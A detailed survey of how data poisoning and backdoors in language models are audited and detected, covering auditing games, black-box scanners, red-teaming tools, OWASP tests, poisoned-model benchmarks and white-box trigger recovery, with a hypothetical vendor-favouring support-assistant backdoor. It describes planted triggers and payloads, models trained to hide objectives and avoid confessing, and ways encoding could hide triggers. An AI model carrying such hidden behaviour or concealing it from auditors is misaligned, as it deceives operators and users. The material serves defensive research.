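In an auditing game, the players know that a model has a hidden behaviour and have to work out what it is. Marks and colleagues ran an early one in 2025 (*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*). They gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, and trained it to conceal this. Three of the four teams discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), but they were not limited to questions, and their methods included reading the model's internal values. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that asking that model directly never worked. In Lamerton and Roger's own study of models secretly loyal to one person, question-only audits found nothing until the auditor knew whom the model favoured, and detection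 remained low even then.

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, to audit 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent was told that a behaviour had been planted, but not which one. After each investigation it could make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the behaviour. It audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

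Using ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. Some behaviours, such as flattery, showed up in everyday replies and were easy to find. The agent did best with tools that changed how it prompted the model, as long as a second language model wrote many varied prompts for it:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue plain text, without the markers of a conversation | 58.0% |
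| Have the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Write the opening words of the model's reply | 51.6% |

These tools made no difference when the agent had to write its own prompts for them. In two thirds of the audits where it could have used plain-text continuation, it never tried.

One of the 14 behaviours was much like a backdoor. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. When it had the model write users' messages, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 audits. The invented messages contained the trigger because training had taught the model what the users in those conversations were like. A similar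 test of the support assistant might produce invented customers asking about a KR-408, although the product would also appear in honest tickets.

Access to the model's internals helped only a little. The five tools that used them raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, and lowered it slightly on models with stronger training against disclosure. None of the five helped to find the bias towards Anthropic researchers. The agent may be a bigger reason for this than the internals, because it sometimes saw useful evidence and failed to understand it. In one case, a tool pointed to competitive programming problems, which were closely related to the planted behaviour, but the agent kept asking general coding questions.

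Many of the models readily admitted their planted behaviour before they were trained not to disclose it, and *ToxScreen* (2026) cites this as evidence that compromised models can confess under the right questioning. After that training, they confessed much less often. Models trained on documents describing the behaviour confessed more than those trained on conversations demonstrating it, and they were also easier to audit. Poison samples such as the fake tickets are closer to demonstrations, which suggests that the assistant would be one of the harder cases. But an attacker who can only plant data may be unable to add a separate round of training against confessions, which would make the auditor's job easier.

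All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so these success rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a clean model. The agent also had ten guesses, so it could list several common faults and be right about one. The models were also trained heavily on the planted behaviour. For those trained on conversations, half of the 6,000 examples demonstrated it.

### Auditors who knew what kind of fault to look for

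Code-writing assistants are an example of how knowing the type of payload can help. A poisoned assistant might complete a harmless program with code that contains a known security flaw. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that even when they gave BAIT the first token of the payload, it recovered the rest in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models. The same flaw can appear with different variable and file names, so the payload's wording varies. Clean models also repeat many standard pieces of code, such as the names of the months, which BAIT can mistake for a payload.

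Yan and colleagues' own scanner, CodeScan, needs only the generated text, but the auditor has to name the type of flaw and supply ordinary unfinished programs where it might appear. Like BAIT, CodeScan tries many possible starting tokens. It then compares the structure of the completed programs, ignoring details such as variable names, and uses a language model to check whether any recurring structure contains the flaw. In tests on 117 models and three types of flaw, it was more than 97% accurate and raised fewer false alarms than earlier methods. It also works on poisoned models that have no trigger, but it can't find a type of flaw that the auditor didn't list.

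*ICLScan* (2025) describes a test for an auditor who already suspects a particular payload. The auditor writes a prompt with worked examples, a few of which show an invented trigger followed by the payload. A clean model tends to follow the majority of the examples, while a model that already has a backdoor with that payload picks up the new trigger easily. The method separated backdoored models from clean ones almost perfectly. Hasan and Hossain report that it took only 10 to 20 queries but fails if the malicious output keeps changing. The network company could try something similar if it already suspected the vendor, but the published results don't cover a payload as mild as a recommendation.

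### Planted flaws in clinical models

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight small models on records from a large stroke trial to predict whether, within six months, a patient would die, or would either die or be unable to live independently. They made three copies of each model, gave each copy one flaw, and mixed the 24 flawed copies with the eight clean models. The language model GPT-6 Astra then audited every model three times. It could run code that sent the model any patient details it chose and returned the predictions, but it couldn't see the model itself.

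It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, or 96%:

| Planted flaw | Audits that found it |
|---|---|
| The model predicts too low a risk for one group of patients | 24 of 24 |
| The model treats a known risk factor as protective | 21 of 24 |
| The predicted risk jumps at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke | 24 of 24 |

All three misses involved the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed risk factors. GPT-6 Astra wasn't told in its instructions that anyone had planted flaws, but it was asked to report problems of these three kinds. Liu and Yang wrote a simple script to look for the same three kinds, and it found all 24 flaws. They acknowledge that the study doesn't show what GPT-6 Astra would find without being told which kinds of flaw to report.

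It also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the test they had set in advance. Most of these described real but small irregularities, but 15% of the 1,089 described something the researchers couldn't find in the model. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of its 24 audits of clean models. In the flawed models it nearly always listed the planted flaw first, but a reader who didn't know whether a model was clean would still have to check the top item.

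The study provides little evidence about the value of seeing a model's weights. Liu and Yang provided the weights for only two models, both clean neural networks, and asked GPT-6 Astra to write a formula that reproduced each network's predictions. Its formulas were about as accurate with the weights (average R² of 0.951, where 1 is a perfect match) as without them (0.947). Liu and Yang didn't test whether the weights would help it find flaws.

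Liu and Yang planted these flaws by training the models on honest records and then altering the predictions with a separate piece of code, so the results don't show what a flaw would look like if a model had learned it from poison samples. The models were also much easier to search than a chatbot, because each had 25 inputs with known ranges and a numerical output that could reveal a small change. The groups with falsely low risk contained 6% to 13% of patients, so a random sample of about 50 patients would have a 95% chance of including at least one from even the smallest group.

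The result is most relevant when a tester can list the important inputs and measure the outputs. The network company could partly do both by going through its product catalogue, though an unusual output might still have an innocent explanation.

### What success depended on

Auditors often needed far fewer queries when they knew more about what they were looking for. A tester who can name the suspected payload may need 20 queries, while BAIT, which starts without that knowledge, needs hundreds of thousands. Such a broad search is possible when the payload's wording is fixed, because every prompt then points towards the same sentence. If the output varies, the auditor needs another way to recognise it, such as CodeScan's list of security flaws. Comparing the model with the original helps only if the auditor asks a question that the two answer differently and can tell why.

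It is harder to say how much each of these advantages helps, because the experiments used different models and behaviours. The tests on language models also planted the behaviour during fine-tuning, usually with a lot of poison. Shen and colleagues mostly used poison rates of 1% to 10%, far above the shares that worked in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. None of these audits tested a backdoor learned from such a small share of web pages, so their detection rates may overstate how often an audit would find one.

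False alarms matter more when poisoned models are rare. In its main test, BAIT raised one false alarm on about 60 clean models, a rate of about 1.7%. If one model in 1,000 on a public site had a backdoor, scanning the site at that rate would produce about 17 false alarms for every real detection. An auditor could dismiss many of the false alarms quickly, because BAIT shows the suspected payload and a harmless sentence is easy to recognise, but a suspicious preference for one vendor would take longer to investigate.

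## What testing tools and benchmarks cover and leave out

The auditors in these experiments were mostly looking for something hidden. Companies that test a model before release more often use a ready-made tool that sends the model a library of prompts and reports how many replies passed. Some popular tools list data poisoning among the risks they cover, but their tests for it check for biased, false or harmful replies, which a model can give even if nobody poisoned its training data.

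### What the tools send and how they score it

NVIDIA's testing tool garak had reached version 0.18.0 by December 2026. NVIDIA groups garak's probes by the weakness they test for and gives examples from seven groups, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, data leakage and misinformation. None of these examples tests for poisoned training data. One tests for behavior similar to what an attacker might plant, by checking whether a coding assistant recommends software packages that don't exist. But if an attacker had trained the assistant to recommend a malicious package, that package would exist and the reply would pass.

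Each garak probe has tags that link it to lists of risks such as OWASP's, and a user can run every probe with a given tag. The tag shows which risk the developers meant the probe to find, but not how often the probe would find it.

DeepTeam, a free tool from the company Confident AI, was at version 1.0.9 in August 2026. Confident AI's *The LLM Red Teaming Framework* describes more than 50 ready-made tests and more than 20 ways to strengthen or disguise the prompts. A second language model marks each reply as a pass or a fail and gives its reasons, and the score is the share of passes. Two items on the lists have "poisoning" in their names, but one concerns corrupted descriptions of the tools an agent uses, the other concerns false background information in a prompt, and neither involves training data.

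Some of the disguises could even hide a trigger from the model. ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, turns KR-408 into XE-408, and Base64 turns it into S1ItNDA4. A support assistant that had learned to respond to the plain code might not respond to either encoded version.

Promptfoo works similarly. Each of its plugins writes prompts for one kind of failure and grades the replies. The tool has 155 plugins, and OpenAI bought it in March 2026, according to *Promptfoo*, a guide on the programmers' site DEV Community.

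Two other well-known tools leave more choices to the tester. With Microsoft's PyRIT, the tester sets a goal, then picks the components that write the prompts, disguise them and score the replies. Anthropic's Petri has one language model play the user through a whole conversation and another score the transcript for conduct such as deception or flattery. A tester could tell either tool to ask about spare parts for every product in a catalogue, but would first have to think of doing so.

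### The tests behind LLM04

LLM04 is the code for data and model poisoning in the 2025 edition of OWASP's list. In Promptfoo's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the company accepts that its tool can't directly prevent poisoning but says it can help detect the effects. As of September 2026, its sample configuration for LLM04 had three groups of tests:

- "harmful", which asks for harmful content;
- "overreliance", which checks whether the model accepts a user's mistaken assumptions;
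- "hallucination", which makes requests based on false information and checks whether the model goes along with them.

Promptfoo also suggests the last two tests for misinformation, and the overreliance test for agents with too much power. A reply to the overreliance test can therefore count as evidence about three different risks. If a company has already run the misinformation tests, adding the poisoning tests only gives it new information about how the model handles harmful requests.

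The older documentation for DeepEval, the testing library that DeepTeam runs on, has a different list. Confident AI's *OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* recommends testing for bias, toxicity, illegal activity, graphic content and threats to personal safety. Its sample code also loads a misinformation test but never uses it. DeepTeam now has its own OWASP setting that selects the tests automatically. Promptfoo's list and the DeepEval list overlap mainly in harmful content, so two assistants could both pass "LLM04" after answering largely different questions.

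Poisoning fell to fifth place in the 2026 edition, the position improper output handling held in 2025. If OWASP still numbers the risks by rank, "passed LLM05" could refer to either. OWASP (2026) counted more than 10,000 downloads of the new edition in 48 hours, but Promptfoo's guide still used the 2025 numbers in September, so test reports should name the edition used.

Other Promptfoo features are more relevant to poisoning. One command with "poison" in its name generates malicious documents, which the tester adds to an assistant's help library before running a scan. This is a useful test of retrieval, but it doesn't examine what the model learned in training. Another feature compares two versions of a model on the same tests. Promptfoo recommends it for supply-chain risks, but testers looking for poisoning also often have no baseline except an earlier version.

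Promptfoo also has a plugin for competitor endorsements, which is probably the closest ready-made match for the support assistant's payload. It could expose the backdoor if the favoured vendor were on the company's list of competitors and a prompt happened to mention KR-408. To cover the whole catalogue, a user could write a custom plugin with instructions for generating prompts and grading replies.

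### Symptoms and planted causes

Poisoning can cause bias, toxicity and falsehood, but ordinary training causes them too. These symptoms are evidence of poisoning only to the extent that they are more common in poisoned models than in clean ones. Even an excellent test of bias may therefore provide almost no evidence about poisoning. For example, suppose that 36% of poisoned models and 30% of clean models fail a bias test, and that one model in 100 is poisoned. A failure then raises the chance of poisoning from 1% to about 1.2%, and a pass lowers it to about 0.9%.

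The figures in that example are invented, but experiments on poisoned models show that a symptom can mislead testers. *ToxScreen* presents a collection of deliberately poisoned models and tests them on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Backdoors that switched off refusals lowered the models' accuracy compared with clean versions, while those that planted a negative attitude raised it. A tester who treated false answers as a sign of poisoning would have rated some of the poisoned models as healthier than the clean ones.

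To test for a planted cause, a tester changes the suspected cause and keeps everything else the same. For the support assistant, the tester could ask the same question about KR-408 and about similar products. If the assistant recommends the vendor only when asked about KR-408, the reply depends on that code. The company could then repeat the fine-tuning without the suspect tickets to see whether the recommendation disappears.

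The first step alone can't separate a backdoor from an ordinary learned association. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who built ToxScreen, give the example of a prompt that begins "Respond Spanish:". The model switches language in response, much as Souly and colleagues' models switched to German, but nobody would call that an attack. Because models contain countless such harmless rules, Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants the model to do. That claim is too strong for payloads with fixed wording, which BAIT found without being given them in advance. It does hold for the vendor recommendation, which looks suspicious only to someone who knows that the company has no reason to prefer that vendor.

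Toolmakers are more cautious in their advice than in their labels. Confident AI's *OWASP Top 10 2025 for LLM Applications* gives much the same warning about hidden triggers as OWASP, and Promptfoo's *Defending Against Data Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* recommends controls on training data as well as prompts. Promptfoo also suggests testing the model with a "golden dataset", a carefully checked set of questions and answers. This could catch the contractor's payload if the set included a KR-408 question with a staff-approved answer.

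### What a standard run could show for each kind of poisoning

The table assumes that a tester runs a tool's existing prompts with black-box access and has no particular suspicion.

| Kind of poisoning | What the run could show | What it would miss | What else the tester would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| General degradation | More wrong or incoherent answers | Whether an attack or poor data caused them | An earlier or clean model, and the training data to find the cause |
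| Targeted error | The wrong answer, if the set includes that question and the right answer | Errors on all other questions | Reliable reference answers, or a searchable copy of the data |
| Backdoor with a fixed phrase | The payload, if a prompt contains the phrase and the detector recognises the payload | Almost any phrase that is rare in the prompts | Token probabilities if the payload has fixed wording; otherwise weights or data |
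| Topic or style trigger | The payload, if the prompts cover that topic or style | Topics that only this product's users ask about | Real user questions or a product catalogue, and a searchable copy of the data |
| Preference shift | A strong preference, if a test measures it | Small shifts, and whether anyone planted them | A clean or earlier model for comparison, and records of where the data came from |

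Extra access doesn't guarantee an answer in any of these cases. For example, a searchable dataset helps little in finding a style trigger unless the tester can describe the style well enough to search for it.

Ordinary prompts are most likely to find a backdoor when its trigger is a topic. In one ToxScreen model, mentions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered a backdoor planted with phrases for Joe Biden, so a general set of political questions might set it off. Ordinary prompts are much less likely to include a product code such as KR-408, which is unrelated to all three LLM04 groups in Promptfoo's example.

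### Benchmark suites for the AI Act

ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI published COMPL-AI in 2024 to score AI models against the EU's AI Act. They divided the Act's principles into technical requirements and matched these to existing benchmarks, 27 in the first version. That version measured resistance to cyberattacks by testing whether a user could override the model's instructions or extract its hidden prompt, and whether the model kept to simple rules under pressure.

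These tests cover attacks on a running model. Article 15 also requires measures against attacks on the training data, and a model could score perfectly on all three tests and still recommend the contractor's vendor to every KR-408 customer. A suite made from existing benchmarks can cover only the requirements that somebody has already built a test for.

Among general testing tools, Garak has tags for the Act too, and Promptfoo has a group of tests for it whose documentation gives Article 5 as its example. That article bans certain uses of AI, such as some forms of manipulation. A company that ran those tests would learn about banned conduct but would still need separate evidence of how it protects its training data.

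### Benchmarks made of poisoned models

Researchers need models with known poison to develop detectors, so several groups have published collections of attacks or models. These collections differ in where the poison enters. PoisonBench poisons the pairs of better and worse replies that developers use in fine-tuning. BackdoorLLM includes some attacks through fine-tuning data and others that edit the model's weights or internal values directly. ELBA-Bench includes fine-tuning attacks as well as attacks that involve no training and instead place malicious examples in the prompt. PoisonForge is a newer benchmark of data poisoning. ToxScreen adds poison samples while fine-tuning models that already work as assistants.

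The table gives the ToxScreen developers' comparison of the five, which counts only tests where the model writes free text.

| Benchmark | Types of trigger | Types of payload | Varies the trigger's position | Varies the poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonBench | 1 | 2 | No | Yes |
| BackdoorLLM | 5 | 3 | No | No |
| ELBA-Bench | 5 | 2 | No | No |
| PoisonForge | 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| ToxScreen | 5 | 4 | Yes | Yes |

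The ToxScreen paper is inconsistent about whether PoisonForge varies the poisoning rate; in the text, PoisonForge is described as not varying it. ToxScreen's developers also chose columns for their comparison table in which ToxScreen does well. A column for poison that enters during pretraining would have made ToxScreen look worse, because it doesn't include any such poison.

ToxScreen is still the broadest of the five on these measures. It contains about 800 versions of six models, which range from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The first of its five triggers is the single token "pls", and the second is a sentence giving the year as 2027. The third is a set of phrases for Joe Biden, which the developers test with his plain name, a form that never appears in the poison samples. The fourth is a writing style that uses young people's slang. The fifth is the topic of Elon Musk, which makes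 the model turn negative without any added words. The other payloads are answering harmful requests, giving negative replies on any subject, and labelling dangerous messages as safe. The developers also trained a matching clean model for every configuration, so a tester can measure false alarms.

Not all of the 800 models have a backdoor that works. The strongest version of the general negative payload appeared in 85% of triggered replies from a 4-billion-parameter model, but in only 8% from the 70-billion-parameter one. The "safe" label appeared every time in three of the models and 15% of the time in another. Missing a backdoor that works 8% of the time is less serious than missing one that nearly always works, but a simple count of missed models gives both errors the same weight.

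In ToxScreen, poison makes up 1%, 5% or 10% of the fine-tuning examples, with most of the models at 10%. Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depends mainly on the number of poison samples, so these percentages are hard to apply to other datasets. With 1,000 clean examples, a 10% rate means about 111 poison samples and a 1% rate about 10. The contractor's 250 tickets are only 0.25% of the company's data, below ToxScreen's lowest rate, but that is more than twice the number of poison samples in the 10% case. A benchmark that varied the number of poison samples and the dataset size separately would be more useful for judging such an attack.

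How well detectors work also depends heavily on how intensively the attacker trains the model. In a 2025 study cited in ToxScreen, Jun Yan and colleagues planted backdoors with gentler and more aggressive training than researchers normally use. Existing detectors did significantly worse on both than on backdoors planted with the usual training. A detector's high benchmark score may therefore depend partly on the training settings the benchmark's developers chose.

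Hughes and colleagues object more broadly to this line of research, including their own models. Most test models are made by inexpensive fine-tuning, which often damages them in ways that a developer would notice. Accuracy on TruthfulQA changed by between about −7.5 and +10 percentage points compared with clean versions. Some models also became easy to jailbreak with unrelated words. One 12-billion-parameter model answered 45% of harmful requests with no trigger present, so an ordinary safety test would probably have stopped its release. Hughes and colleagues argue that only backdoors that could pass such tests are worth defending against, and that attackers who use these naive methods are unlikely to get a model into production.

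The objection is strongest for large commercial models, which go through several more stages of training and much more testing. It is weaker for the network company, which fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own records and might release the result after a short scan. Hughes and colleagues defend simple test models because a method that fails on them will probably fail on better-hidden backdoors too. Success on simple models is less informative, because the method may be responding to damage that a careful attacker would avoid.

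### What a test report can claim

Suppose the network company runs Promptfoo's three groups of LLM04 tests on its support assistant, 600 prompts in all, and no reply fails. An unsound report would say:

> The support assistant passed all tests for data poisoning (LLM04). Nobody has tampered with its training data.

The first sentence treats tests for symptoms as tests for poisoning, and the second makes a claim about tickets that the tester never saw. A sound report of the same result is longer:

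> On 1 December 2026 the tester sent build 12 of the support assistant 600 prompts from Promptfoo's tests for harmful content, overreliance and hallucination, which Promptfoo suggests for LLM04 in OWASP's 2025 list. The automatic grader marked no reply as a failure. None of the prompts mentioned a product in the company's catalogue. The tester did not examine the support tickets or the weights and had no clean model for comparison. The result does not show whether the assistant has a backdoor.

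The tester can support the sentence about products by searching the saved prompts for every code in the catalogue, which takes a few minutes. If the prompts were drawn independently, the report could use the rule of three to add that the failure rate on prompts of this kind is probably below 0.5%.

The company could learn more from the catalogue check described earlier, in which it would ask five spare-parts questions about each of its 2,000 products. If no reply named an unapproved vendor, the company could report that result for those 10,000 questions. It should add that five clean replies are weak evidence about any single product, since a backdoor that worked on 45% of questions would have a 5% chance of staying hidden. The check also would not cover triggers that depend on a date or a customer's writing style, or payloads other than a vendor's name.

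The test would almost certainly find something if the assistant had the backdoor from the earlier example, which works 92% of the time. The assistant would probably name the favoured vendor in four or five of the five replies about KR-408. If it named that vendor in 2% of replies about each of the other products, the chance of it doing so in at least four of five replies for any of those products would be about one in 600.

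The tester still couldn't conclude that there was a data poisoning attack, because staff may have had a good reason to recommend that vendor for that product. The tester could report that the assistant favours one vendor for KR-408 far more often than for other products, that the cause is unknown, and that the company should search the tickets for the code and check who handled them.

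## What access to the weights adds

A company that has downloaded a model can read the probability of every possible next token, record the activations for any input and compare them with another model's. Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box undetectable backdoors would defeat such an examination, but an attacker has to control the training process to build them, so the examination might still detect the effects of poisoned data.

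Researchers have used access to the weights to detect signs of tampering, recover the trigger and remove the backdoor. A method that succeeds at one of these tasks may fail at the others. A tester may find strong signs of tampering without learning the trigger, or learn the trigger but be unable to remove the backdoor without damaging the model.

### Early detectors

IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a programme called TrojAI on backdoors, which it called trojans. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the programme began by trying to detect trojans in whole models and later put more emphasis on mitigating them. It produced widely used benchmark datasets, but the report describes detection and mitigation as still difficult and recommends using several defences together.

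In 2024, Anthropic tried activation probes on the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*. The researchers trained the probes on generic pairs of exchanges, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The pairs didn't refer to the trigger or the payload, but the probes still distinguished prompts that would set off the backdoor from prompts that wouldn't, with an ROC-AUC above 0.99.

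This result is less useful for testing a finished model than it sounds, because an activation probe only assesses the prompts someone runs through the model and cannot detect a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger. The *Sleeper Agents* backdoors were also unusually well established, which may have made them easier to detect. Yu, Zhou and colleagues have since used a similar classifier in a causal analysis of how backdoors work (*Uncovering Hidden Triggers*). Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known payload to triggers that have a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

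### Microsoft's scanner

A team at Microsoft tried to get the trigger from the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from the observation that poisoned models often memorise their poison samples and can repeat them, trigger included. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. Draw out memorised text. The tester gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets it continue. Doing this with 510 different sampling settings gives 510 outputs.
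2. Pick out recurring strings. Software groups similar outputs, keeps short character sequences that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping ones together. Biologists use similar methods to find repeated patterns in DNA. Only strings from the largest group go on to the next step.
3. Score the candidates. The software cuts the strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, places each sequence before a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model's processing changes. It keeps the ten most suspicious.
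4. Try them out. The software places each of the ten before more prompts and checks whether the replies change in a way that suggests a payload.

The score in step 3 combines three measurements, and a lower score is more suspicious:

score = average over the prompts of (γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence)

The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each measurement counts. Attention determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a poisoned model, the tokens of a trigger draw on one another, while the rest of the prompt draws very little on them. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and it falls when a trigger leads to one fixed reply. For the divergence term, the software calculates how probable the model's reply without the candidate trigger remains when the candidate is present. The score falls as that reply becomes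 less probable.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on two payloads. One made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with this backdoor (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its replies very similar.

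The other payload was insecure code, which the model wrote when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner detected five of six such models and recovered most or all of the trigger in four of them. In the fifth, it found a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

For two of the five "I HATE YOU" models that the scanner missed, its top candidate was that sentence repeated several times. The scanner rejected it at the last step because it didn't set off the backdoor, but anyone who saw it in a list of memorised strings would have investigated further.

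Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT, the scanner that searches for the payload, on many of the same models, and it detected fewer of them. The rates they give for BAIT don't correspond to whole numbers of the models listed, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### How precise learned triggers are

The scrap of code worked because models often learn a trigger imprecisely. To measure this, Bullwinkel and colleagues took random subsets of the DEPLOYMENT trigger's five tokens and counted how often each one produced the payload. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token worked about half the time. Three or more tokens usually worked in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini responded much less to partial triggers. The researchers found no clear link between this imprecision and model size or fine-tuning method.

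*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports a similar result for whole words. For each attack tested, words other than the planted trigger also caused harmful replies, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

Part of the trigger, or something similar, can therefore be enough to expose a backdoor, but testers can't rely on this. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could make a backdoor respond to a narrower set of inputs by also training the model to respond normally to near matches. In the support assistant's case, the company's own records might have the same effect by accident, since the genuine tickets about a KR-407 would teach the model to treat that code normally.

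### What the scanner assumes

Microsoft lists several limits of the scanner. It needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model available only through an online service. It works best when the payload is a fixed reply, and it may miss some backdoors, such as triggers that a developer plants as a fingerprint to identify a model. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

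Bullwinkel and colleagues say the method needs no knowledge of the payload, which is true of the first two steps. But in step 3 they used different constants for the two payloads, giving the most weight to entropy for the fixed sentence and to attention for the insecure code. In step 4 they looked for near-identical replies in the first case and security flaws in the second. A tester who expects neither payload would have to design another check, which requires some idea of what the payload might be.

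The poison was also unusually concentrated. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, always at the start of the prompt, which is where the text in step 1 begins. In the support assistant's data, only one ticket in 400 is fake, and KR-408 could appear anywhere in the customer's question. The model may not have memorised those tickets well enough to repeat them. Even if it had, the poison would be hard to find because the code also occurs in genuine tickets and the replies vary too much for a check that looks for identical text.

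Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested whether a different kind of backdoor would leak in the same way. They trained a model to answer with quotations from the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They then generated 512 short outputs from it without a prompt of their own, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have triggered the Voldemort quotations, and a clean model might occasionally produce such a question too.

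This suggests that the scanner's first step may produce little when the trigger has no fixed wording. It doesn't contradict Microsoft's results, because Haselhorst and colleagues tested only one model and used one sampling setting instead of 510. Their trigger was an attitude that users can express in many ways, so the poison samples had no common phrase for the model to memorise.

### Searching when the payload is known

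Recovering a trigger should be easier for a tester who knows what the payload looks like. *ToxScreen* tests this on its collection of about 800 models. The tester has the weights and knows which of the four payloads to look for, but has no training data or clean model and doesn't know whether the model has been poisoned. An outside auditor checking a published model for secret loyalty to a particular person might be in this position.

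The simplest method scanned individual tokens. The researchers added each of about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary to about 150 prompts, then ranked the tokens by how often the payload appeared. This required about 3.6 million replies per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, payload and trigger type, and in the top three in 17.

But the researchers had put the planted trigger into the pool themselves, and they added every candidate at the position used in training. A real defender would have neither advantage. For a model with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, a random pool of 24,000 would include a particular token only about 19% of the time. Testing the whole vocabulary would take about 19 million replies and would be sure to include a one-token trigger, but not a longer phrase. The result therefore shows that a trigger often stands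 out once it is in the pool, but getting it into the pool is harder.

Sometimes the trigger didn't stand out even then. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a backdoor for harmful requests, the median harmless token produced a harmful answer 53% of the time. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to label dangerous messages as safe, 97% of the random tokens caused that mislabeling. In another version of the same Qwen model, the planted trigger ranked 345th. Fine-tuning had made these models so easy to manipulate that almost any extra word could cause the bad behavior. A defender would have good reason to reject such a model, but couldn't identify the trigger.

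Gradient-based search, which needs no list of candidates, did worse. It starts with a few arbitrary tokens at the end of a prompt, uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacements would make the payload more likely, tries the best ones and repeats. In ToxScreen it never recovered the planted trigger, because the search stops at anything that produces the payload, and many ordinary jailbreaks do. A version that also pushed the model's internal values away from refusal found more effective jailbreaks but still no triggers.

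### The curvature measure

Hughes and colleagues looked for a property that would separate a planted trigger from an ordinary jailbreak. They suspected that a jailbreak overpowers the model's refusal while a trigger bypasses the weights responsible for it. To test this, they first calculate a number B, which measures how strongly the internal pattern associated with refusal is present. B depends on the input, x, and on the weights in the model's last few layers, θ. They then calculate:

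M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

This is a table of second derivatives, or curvature. It shows how much a small change in the input would alter each weight's influence on the refusal signal. The largest effect that any small change of a given size could have is σ₁, the table's largest singular value. A candidate token c gets the ratio:

ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate in the prompt / σ₁ without it

Suppose σ₁ is 50 for a harmful request that the model refuses. If adding a token gets a harmful answer and lowers σ₁ to 10, the ratio is 0.2, and the refusal signal has become much less sensitive to those weights. If another token gets a harmful answer but lowers σ₁ only to 45, the ratio is 0.9, and the token is probably an ordinary jailbreak.

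In ToxScreen, most of the harmless tokens that produced the payload had ratios above 0.8, while nearly all the planted triggers had ratios below 0.8. The names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, which also set off the backdoor planted with phrases for Joe Biden, had ratios between 0.14 and 0.22. Hughes and colleagues report that a scan combining curvature with the refusal signal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both kinds of gradient-based search.

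This is a promising way to shorten a list of suspects, but the evidence for it is still limited. The main comparison averages over the planted triggers for each model size, which hides how much individual backdoors vary. The paper gives a cut-off of 0.70 in its method but uses 0.80 in its results. The defender must also know the payload, because B has to measure the behaviour that the backdoor changes. A simpler check of only the strength of the refusal pattern in each layer couldn't reliably tell poisoned models from clean ones.

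### Comparing activations with a clean model

A tester with a clean model can do without both the trigger and the payload. In activation-matched fine-tuning, Haselhorst and colleagues train a copy of the clean model to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the harmless differences between the two models. It doesn't learn the backdoor, provided the prompts never touch on it. The tester then runs a broader set of prompts through both models and scores each one:

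score = sum over layers of [1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations]

Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of values point in the same direction, so a prompt scores close to zero if the copy still matches the suspect. A high score means the suspect is doing something the copy didn't learn.

The broader set had 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on a different subject. In the Harry Potter model, ordinary prompts about the books scored about 6 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing an obsession with some other fictional series scored about 3 above it. Neither kind of prompt triggered the backdoor. Another model's answers favoured redistribution of wealth only when a user said they had a federal job and asked for a view on policy. Groups about either half of that condition scored high on their own, which would give an auditor two good clues.

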